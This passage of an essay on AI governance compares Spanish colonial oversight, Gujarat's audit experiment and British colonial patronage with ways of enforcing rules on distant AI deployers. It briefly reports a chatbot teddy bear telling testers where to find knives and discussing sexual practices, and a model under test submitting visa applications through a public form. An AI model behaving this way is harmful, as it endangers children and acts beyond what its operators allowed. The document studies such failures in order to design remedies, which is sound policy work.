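One inquiry in Arequipa got further. Sebastián de Mosquera, a treasury accountant, had auctioned tribute cloth to a merchant on credit, although another merchant would have paid cash. In return, Mosquera took a bribe of one tomín, an eighth of a peso, on every piece. The audiencia in Lima appointed an outside investigator, and the decisions followed in 1598. The merchant who lost the sale could have been a witness with money at stake, and villagers facing a new corregidor seldom had such a witness.

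### The intendants

Spain's Bourbon kings, who took the throne in 1700, reorganised the empire's administration, army and taxes, mostly after 1750. In the 1780s they put new officials called intendants in charge of large districts in Peru and New Spain. A better-supervised bureaucracy might have protected villagers more reliably than a distant court in the capital.

Franco-Vivanco's figures for these years measure what the General Indian Court did, not how the intendants behaved. The court's preference for land claims had weakened earlier in the century, so the intendants cannot have started that change. Franco-Vivanco suggests that better local officials may have made the court less necessary. But the reforms also took money from community funds, which may have left villages less able to afford a case.

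### Why the encomienda declined

The encomienda faded over generations. Charles V had abandoned the plan to end each grant when its holder died, but the Crown kept limiting how many heirs could inherit a grant. Over the same period, most of the people who paid tribute died.

Population loss was enough to make most grants in central Mexico far less valuable, even without a law. Borah and two colleagues estimated that the region's Indigenous population fell from 25.2 million in 1519 to about 1.1 million in 1605, a drop of 96 per cent. An encomendero who started with 1,000 tribute-payers would have had 43 left if his villages shared the average loss and nobody revised his grant. The 1519 figure is an estimate from later tribute and church records and may be too high, but even from a starting population of 10 million, the drop would have been almost 90 per cent.

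The Colca Valley shows that law mattered too. It still had tens of thousands of people in the 1570s, and Yanque Collaguas alone owed tribute worth almost 18,000 pesos a year. Encomenderos there lost their power because the Crown gave it to someone else, not because too few people were left to rule. Mexico's later history also suggests that law played a part, since the Indigenous population grew again in the eighteenth century but the encomienda did not revive. Disease probably did most to make the grants unprofitable in central Mexico, while royal policy decided who would control the survivors and kept the encomienda from recovering.

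The two causes also affected each other. As workers became scarce, the Crown had more reason to protect those who remained. This fits the General Indian Court's greater support for land claims where the population was falling. But rich colonists were also turning from tribute to farming, and they took some of the land they needed from villages. Villagers freed from an encomienda could therefore still be exploited through the loss of their land.

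### Protection that served the Crown

Carrillo argues that the General Indian Court helped Spain colonise Mexico by making Spanish rule look legitimate one case at a time. A villager who asked the viceroy for the return of a field also accepted that the viceroy had the right to decide. The Crown needed Indigenous labour and tribute, and the court helped secure both by keeping villages alive.

The court's record largely supports this objection. Villagers did better against landowners than when they challenged their taxes, and they paid for the court through a tax of their own. Franco-Vivanco also describes lawsuits as a substitute for revolt, which suited a government with few soldiers. In *Indigenous Agency Under Colonization*, a Broadstreet essay on the same research, he calls the Indigenous population the Crown's "ideal partner and whistleblower". Villagers told the viceroy about officials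 and landowners he could not watch himself, and in return he sometimes ruled in their favour.

That bargain could still be worth making. A village that kept its fields could feed itself whatever the viceroy's motives, and thousands of communities and individuals thought the court worth the journey. Many understood what the Crown wanted and framed their complaints to match. But the bargain depended on the Crown's interests staying the same. The advantage of a land claim fell from 18 points before 1700 to 3 points afterwards, and villagers could not make the court return to its earlier practice.

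## Which remedies work for AI deployed at a distance?

Villagers told the General Indian Court about officials it could not watch, and a small levy paid for the villagers' legal help. People affected by AI systems could have a similar way to report harm, with funded legal help. Developers and regulators could also use inspectors whom the inspected company does not choose, cut off customers who break the rules, or make a parent company or buyer pay for harm further down the supply chain.

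The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Economists have tested independent inspection in a large experiment, but on factories rather than AI. There is one well-documented case of cutting off access, which involved a talking teddy bear. The argument for complaint channels and liability in AI still relies heavily on theory and older institutions.

### Complaints from people affected

To complain about an AI system, a person has to know that a company used it on her, find an authority with power over that company, and have the time and money to make her case. New York's hiring law often failed applicants at the first two steps.

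Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the EU AI Act can complain to the national authority that supervises the market. But the Act sets up no fund to help people prepare a complaint, and a rejected job applicant will have little to complain about under its high-risk rules until those rules take effect in December 2027.

Most other countries have built less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found that only 22 per cent of provisions were in binding law. Duties to report incidents usually relied on channels that governments had set up for other purposes, so they covered AI only where the older rules already applied. For instance, a bank might have to tell its supervisor about a faulty credit model, while a landlord using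 similar software to choose tenants might have no regulator to report to. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

So far, campaign groups have been better placed to complain than individuals. A consumer group's tests of the teddy bear got its maker suspended within days. A parent who overheard the same conversation would first have had to work out whose model was inside the toy. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from ai toy companies* describes a letter in which 67 organisations and 42 individuals complained that toymakers do not disclose enough about the models they use. A rule requiring companies to name the model and give an address for complaints would cost very little and would make it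 easier to find out whom to complain to, but it would not reduce the cost of making a case.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that neither the developer's logs nor the people harmed would reveal, but they risk their jobs and sometimes much more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws would have done little to help him, because they protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks he feared were not yet illegal.

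Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. She denied the accusation. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a colleague deciding whether to speak up has the same difficulty.

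American protection for AI whistleblowers is patchy. Congress was still considering proposals in August 2026, and in October the National Whistleblower Center was campaigning for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. California has a law, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially through a new portal. It is too early to know how much workers will use it.

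These measures mainly concern people who work for AI companies. Someone who sees a customer ignore a usage policy is more likely to be a nurse, a recruiter or a reseller's engineer, and may have to rely on older protections in employment or health law.

A government can also make companies report on themselves. In October 2026 the Trump administration required AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The government's statement included no penalty for companies that fail to report. In Burnat and Davidson's model of AI vendors, incident reports make a vendor do more to prevent harm because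 they give the regulator evidence the vendor does not control. A vendor's report on itself provides such evidence less reliably than a report from a patient or a nurse.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on independent inspectors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits for heavily polluting factories in 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The court tried to prevent abuses by limiting an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory and making a false report grounds for losing its licence.

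By 2009 few people trusted the readings. Auditors and factories told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about 200 dollars. Collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost up to four times as much, so some auditors probably took no samples.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the factories to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

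| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool that the researchers had raised |
| Fee per factory per year | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees; in the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 depending on accuracy |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |

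The engineers repeated the auditor's measurements in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Late in the second year they also did this at some factories under the old rules, so Duflo and colleagues could count false reports in both groups.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings put a factory below the legal limit although a repeat check found it above. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a very low reading would. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

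Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This matters for local capture because the regulator had to change who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, but did not have to find better auditors.

Six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58 per cent of the others. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to lose from an honest audit.

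Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they could not measure the effect of each part separately. They give good reasons to think the parts depend on each other. A higher fee alone would not stop a factory from bribing an auditor it had chosen. Repeat checks would have less effect on an auditor who still wanted the factory to hire him next year, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. There is also some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

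The new rules did not get more factories to take part. In each year of the experiment, about 30 per cent of the factories under them submitted no audit report, much the same as under the old rules.

### Who audits AI deployers, and who pays?

AI audits today look more like Gujarat's old rules. Under New York's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays its auditor. The EU AI Act relies heavily on vendors to assess themselves, according to research that Burnat and Davidson review. They also write that a company can negotiate which data and measures an outside auditor uses and what the auditor may publish.

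Government evaluators do not depend on the companies for their fees, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

A regulator could copy the Gujarat rules by charging deployers a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees, assigning auditors to deployers at random and sending a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Audits would cost more. Gujarat's old audits were cheap partly because they were worthless, and the new rules raised the fee by 21,000 rupees per factory, or almost 90 per cent, not counting the repeat checks.

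Measuring AI deployments would be harder than measuring pollution in Gujarat. An engineer can take another sample from the same drain ten days later, but by then a deployer may have changed its model, instructions or documents. The auditor would need saved copies of all three, and records of what staff did with the answers. Pollution also has a numerical legal limit, which many AI rules lack.

Burnat and Davidson's model gives an idea of how much independent audits would need to find. In their earlier example, a 27 per cent chance of harm remained even when customers could switch vendors easily. Adding strong independent audits to the example reduces that chance to zero. The vendor's expected penalty becomes λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ), where Δ is the extra exposure that audits create and the other symbols are as before.

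In the model, the initial risk is 0.60, and the minimum auditability that customers insist on gives the vendor enough reason to remove 0.18 of it. Audits have to supply the remaining 0.42, which is the required value of Δ. This value is the same however hard it is for customers to leave, because audits do not depend on customers' willingness to complain. It would be demanding in practice, and the model assumes that nobody captures the auditors.

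### The teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published test results for toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on an OpenAI model and told testers where to find knives and how to light matches. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also discussed sexual practices in detail and asked about the user's own preferences.

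OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys. OpenAI's records should have included the toys' conversations if the requests reached its servers in the normal way, and the company says it runs automatic checks to protect minors. But OpenAI suspended FoloToy after outsiders published a report, so in this case a complaint prompted the suspension.

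According to the news agency AFP, FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. The bear was on sale again by December. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG tested it again and no longer got the answers about matches or sexual practices. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

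A few months later FoloToy was advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored the company's access. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download. OpenAI did not say enough for outsiders to tell which.

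Kumma did get safer. When PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two other toys failed, a $120 panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo. The bunny's maker had promised a thorough review after failing in 2025.

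OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy may not explain the difference between the bear and the bunny, because FoloToy also faced worldwide bad publicity and a halt in sales, and it may have changed models more than once. The case shows that a developer can cut off a customer quickly. It is much weaker evidence that doing so makes the product safe, since FoloToy could apparently replace the model in days.

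### Checking who is asking

A suspension has little force if the customer can come back under another name. In early 2026, PIRG tested the sign-up checks at five AI companies by applying for developer access. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers wanted to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* says that PIRG had signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", which could have alerted the companies to the intended use.

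The AI developers' policies were stricter than their sign-up forms. Google forbids outside developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys marketed as running on its Gemini models. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but lets toymakers build on its models, and has said the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe.

Asking a question at sign-up would help, even though it would not stop a determined liar. A toymaker who answered falsely could not later claim to have misunderstood the rule, and the developer would have a list of toymakers who answered honestly to watch more closely. Stronger checks, such as company registration documents, make a second account harder to open, but they cost more and put off students and small firms, some of whom would go to the unofficial resellers instead.

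### Why cut-off fails for open-weight models

A developer cuts off an ordinary customer by refusing its requests. If FoloToy had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, OpenAI would have had no requests to refuse. The developer could still sue for breach of the licence if the licence included suitable terms, but first it would have to find out which company was using the model. The developer cannot recall copies of the model, and anyone who has one can pass it on.

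Someone else in the supply chain may still be able to block the product. Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged in 2026. A retailer can remove a toy without knowing which model is inside it, so this remedy also works for open-weight models.

Shops also have difficulty checking so many products. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. They had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age setting as 16 to 18. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) reports at least 28 such toys on sale in Britain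 with no evidence of safety testing. A shop that removes two toys after a consumer group names them still depends on that group to find them.

A government can block a whole class of products instead. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) says California plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January. Officials would not have to test every toy, but the pause would also keep well-made ones off the market.

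### Making the parent or buyer pay

Everyone who handled these toys could hold someone else responsible. OpenAI said that the toymakers had to keep children safe, and Amazon said that it required its third-party sellers to follow the law. Liability can change this by making a company with money pay for harm further down the supply chain, regardless of who was responsible for preventing it under its contracts.

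The law treats a subsidiary as a separate company, so its parent is not normally liable for the subsidiary's debts. If patients win 5 million euros from a subsidiary that owns 1 million, they usually cannot collect the other 4 million. One exception, in English law, is that a parent can owe its own duty to people harmed by its subsidiary's work if the parent took over or closely supervised that work.

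That exception gives a parent company a reason not to supervise its subsidiary. If the parent writes detailed safety rules and checks that staff follow them, claimants have more evidence of supervision than if it stays away. It may therefore prefer not to look, as the bakery owner did. Making the parent liable whether or not it supervised would remove this reason. The parent might respond by closing the subsidiary and selling through an independent reseller, so the law would have to cover resale too.

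Burnat and Davidson make a related argument for penalties that depend on the outcome. If a vendor has to pay whenever its product does harm, it saves nothing by keeping its system hard to inspect. Somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to the product. Careful vendors will also sometimes pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and would probably raise their prices to cover some of that cost.

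A state can often reach the buyer more easily than a foreign developer. Hacker and colleagues also expect many small and medium-sized firms to build AI applications, rather than a few giants with a shared interest in weak enforcement. Firms that had paid to comply would want the state to punish rivals that had not, and could bring some of the lawsuits themselves if the courts made this worthwhile. This 2024 prediction depends on competition. If a country had only two hospital software companies, both might want lenient enforcement.

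Schwab and colleagues found that binding AI duties in current law fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that a regulator already supervised. The drawback is that the authorities usually have to wait until someone has misused a system, because bans in the sample dealt with what people do with a system nearly four times as often as with what it can do.

Older consumer law can sometimes apply to a large company too. In March 2026, two American senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys unfairly and deceptively, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026). Such a case would depend on what the toymaker told parents, regardless of who built the model.

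### A hospital example

The remedies catch different failures, which is easiest to see in one example. Suppose a developer's foreign subsidiary sells a model through a reseller, which builds it into software that sorts referral letters into "urgent" and "routine" for 40 hospitals. The developer's policy requires a doctor to read every letter the model marks as routine.

Each hospital pays 100,000 euros a year and receives 10,000 letters, of which the model marks 6,000 as routine. These figures and the costs in the table are invented, but they allow a rough comparison.

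| Failure | Remedy most likely to catch it | Yearly cost in euros | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital stops reading some routine letters | Randomly assigned inspectors, with repeat checks | 480,000 | Inspectors miss a hospital that skips only a few |
| A patient waits too long because nobody read her letter | A complaints office with paid advisers | 240,000 | She never learns that software sorted her letter |
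| The reseller supplies clinics that the developer never approved | Identity checks and a separate access key for each hospital | 20,000 | The clinics switch to an open-weight model |
| The subsidiary's manager knows and says nothing | Protection for whistleblowers, and liability for the parent | Depends on the claims | The parent avoids finding out |

Suppose doctors at a short-staffed hospital skip one routine letter in 50, or 120 a year. If the model is wrong about one in 40 of these, three patients a year wait too long for urgent treatment. The developer's logs look normal, as they did in the case of the employer ranking CVs.

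An inspector who checks 50 routine letters at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that nobody read. If the hospital left a third of its letters unread, he would be almost certain to find one. At 10,000 euros a visit, inspecting all 40 hospitals and revisiting eight of them costs 480,000 euros, or 12 per cent of what the hospitals pay for the software.

The complaints office costs 60 cents for each letter the hospitals receive. It could find the three patients the inspector missed, but only if the hospitals tell patients about the software and what to do if their treatment seems late. It would also hear from many patients whose delay had nothing to do with AI.

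The separate keys matter most when the developer wants to punish somebody. If all 40 hospitals shared the reseller's key, the developer could stop one careless hospital only by cutting off the other 39, and it would probably hesitate to do that. With separate keys, it can suspend only the careless one. Doctors there would go back to sorting about 190 letters a week by hand, which would take almost ten hours at three minutes a letter. If the hospital switched to an open-weight model instead, the developer could no longer restrict its use of AI, but the national health regulator could still act against the hospital.

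The subsidiary's manager has the most to lose by speaking up, because the contract pays for his department. Suppose a court would order the subsidiary to pay 400,000 euros to each of the three patients, 1.2 million in total, but it owns only 500,000. If the parent is not liable, the group can lose at most 500,000, so inspections costing 480,000 are worth paying for only if they have at least a 96 per cent chance of preventing the harm. If the parent has to pay the full 1.2 million, a 40 per cent chance is enough. At that price, an inspector with a 64 per cent chance of finding the problem and stopping it in time would be worth hiring only if the parent is liable.

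## How far does the comparison hold?

Spain was one of several powers that had to control people an ocean away. If its failures came from something specific to Spain, such as the sale of judgeships, there would be little reason to expect them at an AI company. Britain's colonies and trading companies can help test whether they did, because the people who ran them got their posts in other ways.

### British governors and their friends in London

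From 1854 to 1966 the Colonial Office in London supervised most of Britain's colonies outside India. Until 1930 its minister, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, appointed governors at his own discretion, normally for six years. He learned about each colony largely from its governor, so he could do little to control governors except choose them well and dismiss those who turned out badly.

Xu (2017), in *The Costs of Patronage*, used the careers of 456 governors and the accounts of 70 colonies to test whether governors did better or worse when they had social ties to the minister. A governor counted as connected if he and the minister shared ancestors, both held hereditary titles, or had both been to Eton or to Oxford or Cambridge. Ministers changed about every three years, so a governor could gain or lose a connection during his term through no effort of his own.

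Xu estimates that a governor who went to Eton and raised 100,000 pounds a year under a minister from another school would raise about 96,000 pounds in the same colony after an election brought in an Etonian minister. In Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu attributes the fall mainly to tax exemptions for the settler elite. Connected governors still earned about 10 per cent more, because ministers moved them to larger, better-paid colonies. Phelan suspected that friends at court rescued some Spanish officials after a residencia, and Xu's governors seem to have enjoyed similar protection.

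Both gaps disappeared after an independent board began selecting governors in 1930, though the minister still gave final approval. Xu compared connected and unconnected governors in the same years, so the Depression, which hit both groups, does not easily explain the change. But only about 15 per cent of the 729 appointments included a change in connection, so the revenue estimate depends on roughly 110 of them. The exemptions may also have had lasting effects, since Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, found that countries that had more connected governors are less able to raise tax today.

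Revenue is a poor measure of humane government, because a governor could raise more by taxing villagers harder. Connected governors also had more reported unrest, which is slightly better evidence that the people they ruled were worse off. An AI company could copy the 1930 reform by having a panel choose the heads of its foreign subsidiaries, so that none owed the job to the executive who later judged their work.

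### Two trading companies

The Hudson's Bay Company, which began in 1670, bought furs from Indigenous people at a few posts in northern Canada. Its directors in London came to see private trade, in which employees bought furs for themselves, as a serious threat. In *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argue that the Company could control its managers, and point to its contracts, its control systems and the social structure it built at its posts. Many historians had assumed that slow communication left such companies unable to do this.

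*Masters and Servants* (Stephen, 2006) describes how these controls worked. The directors made employees swear an oath, inspected their parcels and private letters, and in 1682 arranged for customs officers to board a ship at Gravesend. In 1674 they withheld one man's wages until his wife handed over 34 beaver skins. From 1700 they also let employees trap animals and keep half the proceeds if they handed in the furs openly.

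The penalties were heavy compared with what most employees could gain. *Covenant Servants* (Stephen 2009) prints the 1776 contract of John Agnew, a surgeon who earned 40 pounds a year for three years. If he traded privately, he would lose all the wages the Company owed him and pay another 80 pounds. By the end of his term, he could lose 200 pounds if he had drawn none of his pay. A private deal worth 20 pounds would then not have been worth the risk if the Company had more than a one-in-ten chance of catching him. A governor in Peru could make many times his salary, and the Crown had to recover the money from him afterwards, whereas the Company could keep any wages it had not yet paid Agnew.

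Some smuggling continued. In 1736 the directors heard that people were landing illicit brandy, which employees could trade for furs, and offered informers two shillings and sixpence a gallon. The officers at Moose, one of the posts, replied that smuggling there was almost impossible. Two years later another officer reported that people had landed hundreds of gallons at Moose in a single year. Even so, Carlos and Nicholas (1993) fitted a model to the Company's records and estimated that the Company had its managers under control. The officer's report and this estimate could both be right if the smuggling was too small to do much damage to the Company's profits.

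The Company had an easier task than the Crown. It employed no more than 100 people overseas until the 1730s, and officials could easily search its ships in London. It also had good reason to enforce this rule, because private trade reduced its income. The New Laws, by contrast, required colonists to give up income for the sake of other people. The Company's record weakens the idea that distance alone prevents a central authority from enforcing its rules, but it is poor evidence that a company will work as hard to protect outsiders. An AI developer might likewise work harder to collect unpaid bills than to address harm to job applicants.

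The Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, had more trouble with its staff. It lost its monopoly in 1698, and the private traders who then came to the West African coast gave the managers of its forts new ways to cheat it. In *(Un)principled Agents*, Ruderman and van Waijenburg (2023) coded the commands in 292 letters of instruction to the Company's ship captains. After 1698 the Company began telling captains to watch the fort managers, who had traditionally ranked above them.

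The letters record orders, so they can't show how well the captains carried them out. The Company had almost stopped trading in slaves by the early 1730s, but competition might have ruined it even if every manager had been honest. Better surveillance would have made the Company's slave trade more profitable.

### What software changes

The Crown needed people to carry out every rule, but a developer can build some rules into a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. The model then refuses many forbidden requests, whatever the customer wants. One update can reach every customer at once, whereas the New Laws had still not reached the public in Asunción after sixteen years. For built-in rules, Spain's experience makes enforcement look harder than it is. It is a better guide to rules about what people do with a model's answers, such as a rule that a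 doctor must read every letter the software marks as routine.

The table compares an encomienda with the two main ways of getting an AI model.

| | Encomienda | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the centre take it back? | In law, though colonists in Peru fought a war to prevent it | Yes, by refusing the customer's requests | No |
| Can the holder pass it on? | To an heir, within limits | Only by sharing access, which the developer can cut off | Yes, to anyone, at almost no cost |
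| Can the centre see it in use? | Through letters, complaints and inspections | Often, if the contract allows logging | No |
| Can the holder go to someone else? | No, there was only one Crown | Often, after some work | Yes, and the old copy still works |

An encomendero could not duplicate his grant, but a company can copy a model's files in minutes, so a court that makes one company delete them does not remove any copies held elsewhere.

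*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling things that inspectors could find, such as fissile material and missiles. The United States tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but failed to stop people from sharing free programs. Vermeer therefore warns governments against relying heavily on controlling software or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Controls on specialised computer chips might limit who can train a large model, but they would do much less to limit who can use a finished model that runs on ordinary machines.

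Customers who can change supplier also have less to fear from losing access. Suppose a firm earns 1 million euros a year from a service built on a developer's model, and 50,000 of that comes from breaking the usage policy. If the service can't run on any other model, losing access costs the firm the full million. If the firm can move to a rival's model for 30,000 euros, it earns 20,000 more in the first year than it would by complying, even if the developer is certain to catch it. This assumes that the rival allows the forbidden use or fails to notice it.

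Easy switching makes vendors more careful in Burnat and Davidson's model, but it also weakens a developer's threat to cut off a careless customer, and a strict developer may lose business to a lax one. A regulator could reduce this loss of business by imposing the same rule on every developer, so that customers gained nothing by switching. That would not help with an AI model the customer had already downloaded.

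### Rules written abroad

An authority can become better at enforcing its rules without making them fairer. The Crown was the conqueror, though calling it a "centre" that tried to protect people from colonists can make it sound like a humane regulator whose staff disobeyed it. It lived partly on Indigenous tribute, and it licensed slavery after banning it. Its protective laws could also do harm when people obeyed them, as with the order in the Laws of Burgos to burn villagers' old houses.

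AI rules can also repeat a colonial pattern. Many deployers, and many of the people their systems affect, live in formerly colonised countries and have to follow rules that companies and governments elsewhere wrote. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites a United Nations advisory body that examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The body found that seven rich countries were party to all of them and more than a hundred to none.

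Requiring a doctor to approve a chatbot's messages to patients can delay answers at a hospital. Suppose a developer in California applies the same rule to a rural clinic in Kenya with two nurses and no doctor. Pregnant women who send questions to the clinic's chatbot would get no answer, and better enforcement would make things worse for them. If the developer also demanded the clinic's records to check compliance, a foreign company would learn more about the patients, who would still have no say in the rule.

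*Silicon Sovereigns* gives an earlier example of this danger. In the first half of the twentieth century, British and American campaigners proposed an international air force to keep the peace. Many early plans relied on particular countries' forces, often those of the proposer's own country, flying under an international flag. Some drew on governments' experience of using air power to rule their colonies. AI rules that diplomats describe as global could similarly reflect the priorities of the few countries that negotiated them.

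Local rule-making has dangers of its own. In Spanish America, the people nearest to the villagers were often the ones exploiting them. The town council of La Concepción knew far more about Chile than the king did, and it used that knowledge to keep captives in servitude. In Britain's colonies, well-connected governors gave tax exemptions to local settlers. A government today might claim the right to set its own AI rules so that it can use AI to track its opponents.

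National regulators can also lose their independence to the companies they supervise. Hacker and colleagues expect this to happen less where many small firms deploy AI, but they warn that regulators of the big developers have to compete with those companies for scarce experts. Officials who hope for a job at a developer may go easy on it. As a partial solution, they suggest that countries without leading developers form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national body usually has one vote, though they accept that stronger states would keep more influence. Even if Kenya's standards body had a vote, the clinic's patients might still have no influence.

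The reply shows that moving power from California to Nairobi might not be enough, but it does not justify keeping power in California. A developer could meet part of the objection by letting clinics and patients request rule changes and giving written reasons when it refuses. The Crown's subjects could at least petition the king, though people with money and contacts probably found this easier than villagers did. A developer that copied the practice would therefore have to seek out people who would not otherwise write in.

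### What an analogy can establish

Vermeer lists how AI resembles and differs from each earlier technology, without trying to decide which is the closest match, and draws lessons that apply only under certain conditions. For example, controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, but they would be a poor fit for AI that anyone could build on an ordinary computer.

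Spain's colonial history is most relevant when a developer cannot see how people use its model, the deployer gains by breaking the rules, and the only local witness depends on the deployer for income. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers and pays its own auditor could meet all three conditions. A hosted chatbot that refuses to write malicious software meets few of them, because the developer runs the model and can enforce that rule without the customer's help.

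A historical case can prove that something is possible. Viceroy Mendoza's handling of the New Laws proves that officials can honour a law in public while suspending parts of it, and the Hudson's Bay Company proves that a distant employer can keep some control. We cannot use either case to estimate what share of AI deployers will break a rule or how much an extra inspector would help.

The choice of case also affects the conclusion. *Silicon Sovereigns* criticises Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, for basing an argument about public control of AI on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, and suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example. Someone who started with Peru might distrust all local officials, while someone who started with Hudson Bay might put too much faith in searches and withheld wages. Spain's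 archives may also exaggerate disobedience, because people had little reason to write to the king about a town that followed the law.

Vermeer quotes the scholar Matthijs Maas's warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". With AI, we can test some of them by experiment. A regulator could randomly assign independent auditors to half of a group of deployers, as researchers did with Gujarat's factories, and see whether those deployers followed the rules more often than the rest.
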